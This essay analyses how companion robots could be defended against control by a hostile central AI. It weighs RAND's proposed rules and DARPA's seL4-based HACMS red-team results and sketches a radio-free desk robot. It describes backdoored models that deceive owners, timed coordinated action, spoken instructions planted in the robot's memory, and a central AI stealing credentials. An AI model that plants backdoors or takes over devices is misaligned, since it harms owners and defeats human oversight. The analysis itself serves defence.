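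The robots could act together without communicating. If all 10,000 have a clock, a preset date and time is enough to make them act in the same minute. Removing the clock would prevent this, but a robot that reminds people to take their pills needs one.

Testing can't rule out a backdoor. Suppose that the trigger is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are

10,000⁵ = 10²⁰

possible phrases, and a laboratory that tried a million every second would need about three million years. The altered behaviour may not have a trigger at all. A robot that slightly discourages its owner from inviting visitors would pass most tests, and the change might show up only in a comparison of hundreds of households.

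The maker can reduce the danger by keeping the training data, letting outsiders inspect it and retraining the model from scratch if something looks wrong. It could also have another organisation train a second model independently and compare the two models' answers. Both measures help less if the same large AI wrote both sets of data. None of the break-ins at Unitree, DJI or Energize Lab used this method, and an attacker who can steal a password has little reason to use it. But closing every other channel makes this one more attractive.

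### Testing RAND's proposals

Vermeer and colleagues also list possible rules for cars, drones and household robots in the RAND paper that describes their robot attack scenario. They say that anyone applying the rules would have to weigh practical problems and trade-offs.

One rule would ban artificial general intelligence from a robot's control software and allow only narrow AI, specialised for navigation and the robot's task. This would keep a very capable AI from running inside the robot, but not from directing it from outside. Claude Opus 4.7 could direct a robot dog even though the dog's own narrow software controlled its walking. The rule is also hard to apply to a companion robot, because open-ended conversation is the task that most needs a general model. A maker could use such a model for conversation but give it no access to the motors.

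Vermeer and colleagues would allow an AGI to generate the narrow AI on board. This exception creates the backdoor problem, because an AGI that is barred from running in the robot could still shape the model that does. An accompanying rule partly addresses this by forbidding an AGI to build or download a robot controller without direct human authorisation and supervision. But the supervisor can't check the controller by reading its parameters. Redwood, the network that moves NEO, has 160 million of them, and looking at each for one second would take about five years. A signature would therefore show that a person had allowed the controller, which helps establish blame, but not that the controller was safe.

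Another proposal would ban wireless reception except from authorised sources. But a robot has to receive and process a message before it can tell whether the message is authorised. *HACMS*, a case study by the American military research agency DARPA, attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers, the routines that read incoming data. UniPwn was a fault of this kind in a Bluetooth channel meant for owners. Allowing messages from authorised sources therefore keeps much of the risk that the ban was supposed to remove, unless the code that reads them is very small and well checked.

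Vermeer and colleagues would also permit updates only while a robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. This prevents a faulty update from taking effect in the middle of a task. It does much less against a central AI if the charging station is online, because a robot that docks every night could receive new software each time, and a compromised server could still reach the whole fleet by morning. The wired connection helps against this threat only if the station is offline or a person has to approve each update.

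Caps on speed, range of motion and torque are the strongest of the listed safeguards for a companion robot. Vermeer and colleagues suggest, for example, limiting the grip of a robot that lifts older people so that it can't pinch them. The cap has to be built into the hardware so that an attacker who hacks the robot can't remove it.

Another proposal is to give a robot only the computing power it needs, because a robot that can't run a large AGI model is probably less useful to an attacker who has such a model. The cap doesn't help if the robot has a fast connection, since the model can run elsewhere. It also becomes less effective as engineers compress models. A model with 14 billion parameters takes 28 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter but only 7 at half a byte, so a board with too little memory for a model now may be able to run a compressed version later. A cap also reduces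 safety, because small models have generally been worse at noticing hazards.

Several of these rules are based on least functionality, the principle that a device should have only the abilities its task requires. Vermeer and colleagues would make the developer justify each extra sensor, joint or motor. They observe that a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. The principle works well for a robot that reminds people to take pills, which needs a speaker and a clock but no legs. But it conflicts directly with the purpose of a home humanoid, which people buy to do jobs nobody planned for.

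Four other items on the list need a radio: secure wireless access for authorised human controllers, a receiver for keep-away signals, a receiver for safe-shutdown signals, and a beacon that broadcasts the robot's location and status. Vermeer and colleagues reconcile these with their own ban by exempting an encrypted channel reserved for an authorised person. But a robot can check only whether a message carries the right key, not whether a human sent it, so a central AI that got the key could use the emergency channel to control the robot.

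The radio rules make most sense for a drone, which can't just stop in mid-air. A desk robot can stop where it is, so it has little use for a channel that lets a stranger guide it to safety. A beacon could even help burglars find flats that contain a robot for older people living alone. Since Vermeer and colleagues say restrictions should usually depend on context, exempting such a robot would fit their approach.

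### What mathematics did for a drone and a helicopter

Any robot that keeps a radio needs software that can withstand whatever arrives through it. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, HACMS, tested whether mathematical proof could provide such software. It began by giving professional attackers, called the red team, six weeks with several vehicles and all their source code. The team took over a small quadcopter in flight. They made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the maker had probably cared more about making sure someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

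According to DARPA, engineers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, using tools that rule out many common programming errors. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team had another six weeks and access to the source code and design documents, but couldn't get in by radio.

In the next phase of HACMS, the working assumption was that attackers were already inside the system. Engineers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which program can use which memory and devices. Its developers wrote about 10,000 lines of code and some 480,000 lines of computer-checked proof that the code behaves exactly as specified. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven more,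 as Fisher and colleagues report.

seL4 divided the computer into sealed compartments. One contained the critical software, and another ran ordinary Linux with a camera program. The red team got root access to the Linux compartment, so they could run any code they liked there. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but in six weeks they never got out of the compartment or disturbed the flight.

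Boeing's engineers did the same with the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. In 2013, the red team had been able to crash the unprotected version or send it wherever they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), an article by seL4's developers. In February 2017, the protected helicopter flew its course while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The safety pilot on board never touched the controls. (DARPA's account has two test pilots.)

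The same arrangement would suit a companion robot. The maker could put the language model, the camera software and everything else that is large and hard to check in the Linux compartment, and the motor limits and stop button in the protected one. A jailbroken planner then couldn't alter the limits. HACMS did something similar in its last phase, when it built a monitor that kept the helicopter inside a permitted area even if a dishonest mechanic loaded malware.

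### What the proof did not cover

The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and left out attacks that need physical access. Jamming was also outside the proof, since no software can act on a message that never arrives. seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further gaps. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level assembly code in the Arm version and 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. It also assumes that devices with direct access to memory don't misuse it, which is a serious assumption for a robot with a fast camera. It doesn't rule out timing channels, in which the time one program takes reveals a secret to another.

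The seL4 proofs also cover only the kernel, not the whole vehicle. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the link between those proofs and the security of the complete system as informal. An attacker in the camera compartment could still send false pictures to the mission software, which had to check them. In a home robot, false pictures could make the planner mistake a toddler for a cushion, even if the attacker never got out of the camera compartment.

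The larger gap is that the proofs don't protect a robot from a central AI that has stolen the operator's credentials. The engineers also proved that the quadcopter's motor controller will eventually act on any valid, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter. An honest operator wants this guarantee, but it also means that a verified robot would obey such an AI more reliably than an ordinary robot would. HACMS also didn't prove anything about the judgement of a neural network, for which it would be difficult even to write down what "correct" means.

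### What has happened since

According to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, hackers failed to break into the quadcopter when DARPA brought it to the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2021. DARPA says that nobody has succeeded since and that it has used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. These accounts come from the sponsor and the developers, and the tests, at six weeks and a weekend, were short compared with the life of a household robot. But few consumer products have faced attackers who started with the source code and root access.

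The main work since then has been to make such proofs easier to produce and maintain. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* describes a 42-month programme that aims to let ordinary developers use these methods. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), when the seL4 part of the programme started, the proofs held for only five hardware platforms, and an expert had to update them after even simple changes. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since run existing drone software inside a sealed compartment on seL4 without changing its source code. Collins Aerospace (2026) also proposes having language models write specifications that people can inspect more easily than code. This could help with the supervision problem in RAND's rules, because a person may be able to read a page of specification properly.

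Companies outside the military also use seL4. The Chinese carmaker NIO built parts of its SkyOS vehicle software on seL4, and ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025) reports that SkyOS runs in cars of all three NIO brands. A maker of desk robots wouldn't have to repeat the eleven years of proof work, since the kernel and its proofs are free to use.

In 2026, developers completed the proof that the seL4 kernel on 64-bit Arm processors keeps programs from reading each other's data without permission. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* also announced version 17.0.0, which fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel and followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported some of them. seL4 is one of the most thoroughly checked kernels in the world, but the parts without a proof still had security faults. A robot maker therefore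 has to check whether the proofs cover the configuration it uses, and a buyer can learn little from the label "runs on seL4" alone.

### A desk robot with no radio

Suppose a maker wants a companion robot that is as immune as possible to control by a central AI but still worth owning. It weighs 3 kg, stands on a rubber base and has one 30 cm arm weighing 0.3 kg. It has a camera with a shutter, a microphone, a speaker and a small language model on board, but no Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile chip. A switch on the side disconnects the battery.

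A fixed circuit limits the current to the shoulder motor, so it can never produce more than 1.5 newton-metres. At the hand, that gives

1.5 / 0.3 = 5 N

or about the weight of half a litre of water. The gearing keeps the hand below 0.5 m/s, at which the arm has less than 0.04 joules of energy. If the robot fell off a 75 cm table, it would release about 22 joules, so a fall would be far more dangerous than the arm. The arm can't push the robot over the edge, because a rubber base with a friction coefficient of 0.5 resists sliding with nearly 15 N. Three centimetres from the joint, the motor could still squeeze a finger with 50 N, so a cover has to keep fingers out. A separate circuit also cuts off the battery when it gets too hot, whatever the software requests.

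The firmware and the model are stored on a memory chip that the robot can read but not write to, because the chip's write line is physically disconnected until someone holds down a button that the robot's arm can't reach. To install an update, the owner plugs in a memory stick and holds the button. A small starter program checks that enough organisations have signed the file and that its version is newer than the installed one. The version check stops an attacker from bringing back an old fault. Nobody can change the starter program after the robot leaves the factory, so it has to be short enough to check very thoroughly.

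Restarting this robot removes any program that an intruder has run in its working memory, but not the notes it saves from conversations. The robot needs these notes to remember things like the names of its owner's grandchildren. Someone could hide an instruction in them by saying it aloud, and the model would then read it again every morning. The owner can erase the notes with another button, but the robot then forgets the grandchildren's names too.

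An AI system that had altered the model before production could still make the robot lie about pills or turn its owner against her family. It couldn't retrieve recordings or send new orders, except through what the robot hears. A visitor with tools could replace the chips, but at one hour per home, replacing them in 10,000 robots would take one person about five working years. HACMS left out physical attacks for much the same reason. Remote attacks can spread to many machines at once, while physical attacks on the same scale take far more resources.

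The owner gives up quite a lot for this protection. The robot's model will be weaker than the best cloud model, so its conversations will be less interesting and it will misunderstand more. The Next Web mentions tests on real robot data in which a compact two-billion-parameter model more than halved the response time but lost accuracy. Onboard chips improve every year, but this robot will keep the chip it came with. The owner's daughter can't use the robot to check on them from another city, and the robot can't call for help if the owner falls. A separate alarm pendant could do that better, as long as it isn't connected to the robot.

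Slow repairs may be the highest price. Suppose a fault makes each robot give a wrong pill reminder about once in 1,000 days, which means ten a day across 10,000 robots. If the maker could send a fix over the internet within three days, there would be about 30 wrong reminders. If it has to post memory sticks, and half of the remaining owners install the fix every 30 days, the average robot keeps the fault for another 43 days. That comes to

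10,000 × 43 / 1,000 = 430 wrong reminders

plus those on robots whose owners never open the envelope. These numbers are invented, but the direction is right, and ordinary software faults are much more common than hostile AI systems. The maker would need very good reasons to put any function with such consequences on a robot that it can't repair quickly. A separate locked dispenser would be a better place for it.

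A recall is also harder because the maker can't see where its robots are or which version they run. Fisher and colleagues report that a 2015 demonstration, in which two hackers took control of a Jeep on a motorway, led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Cars have registered owners, but a second-hand desk robot probably doesn't, so its new owner may never hear of the fault. But this robot would still talk if its maker went bankrupt, unlike Moxie.

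### If nobody can command it, who can correct it?

The best objection to making companion robots immune to central control is that no central authority could then correct or stop them. If a backdoor or a bad model makes the robots dangerous, their immunity also protects that flaw from anyone trying to remove it. Alt and colleagues note that stopping robots already in homes, hospitals and warehouses may take physical visits, which limits how fast anyone can act, but that a permanent network connection creates its own security and privacy risks.

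Visits would be very slow. Fifty technicians who each visit eight homes a day would need 25 working days to reach 10,000 robots and about ten years to reach a million.

Every robot has a local off switch, so for a 3 kg robot a public warning is probably enough when someone nearby is able and willing to press the switch. A radio announcement reaches most owners in a day. But a bedridden man can't reach a robot on the table, and a woman who believes the doll is her granddaughter may refuse to turn it off. Care homes and relatives would have to act for these people, which is another reason for the maker to keep a list of where its robots went. The switch also doesn't help with harm that nobody notices, such as months of slightly bad advice.

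A different reply keeps central updates but divides the authority to approve them. Five organisations could each hold one key, say the maker, a regulator, a consumer group, a university and an insurer, and the robot would accept an update with any three signatures. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting each key in a year, and each organisation has a 10% chance of being out of reach when an urgent fix is ready. If these events are independent, the results are:

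| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys in a year | Chance that an urgent fix stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | About 1 in 3 million | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys is better than relying on a single key on both counts, so dividing authority doesn't have to make repairs slower. It would also protect against a central AI that had taken control of only the maker, and the other organisations could keep approving repairs after the maker closed. This protection depends on the five key holders being independent. If they all store their keys in the same product, one fault exposes every key. They may also all ask the same AI system to review an update, because none of them can read 100,000 lines of code, and that AI would then in effect control all five approvals. At least two of the holders should check updates with different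 tools and people, and be willing to refuse them.

The maker could also add a remote channel that can only stop the robot. The robot would have a simple receiver that can only open a switch and has no connection to the main computer's memory. An attacker who captured this channel could turn robots off but not steer them. This design resembles RAND's shutdown receiver without the general remote control. In a desk robot, the switch has to cut off the speaker as well as the motor, because speech is the most dangerous thing the robot can still do.

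The stop signal's receiver should check a signature rather than a secret code that the whole fleet shares. This requires some software, but little enough to prove correct with methods like those of HACMS. An attacker who captured the stop channel could still silence 10,000 pill reminders at once, or demand a ransom for turning them back on. In a walking humanoid, the signal would have to start a controlled stop, which also depends on working software.

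An attacker could also jam the stop signal. The maker could instead have the robot run only while it keeps receiving permission, but then jamming or the maker's bankruptcy would turn it off. A light desk robot should keep running without a signal by default, because a person can always use the switch. A strong humanoid is safer if it stops when it loses the signal, even though internet outages will sometimes disable it.

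Who may send the signal is partly a political question. A government that can silence every companion robot in the country could do so for reasons other than safety. Stopping a robot is much less dangerous than reprogramming it, so two of the five signatures might be enough for a stop and three for an update. After a stop, the owner should be able to restart the robot by hand and should receive a printed or broadcast explanation of why it was stopped. A central AI could try to talk the owner into restarting a dangerous robot, but it would have to use another device, because the stopped robot would be silent.
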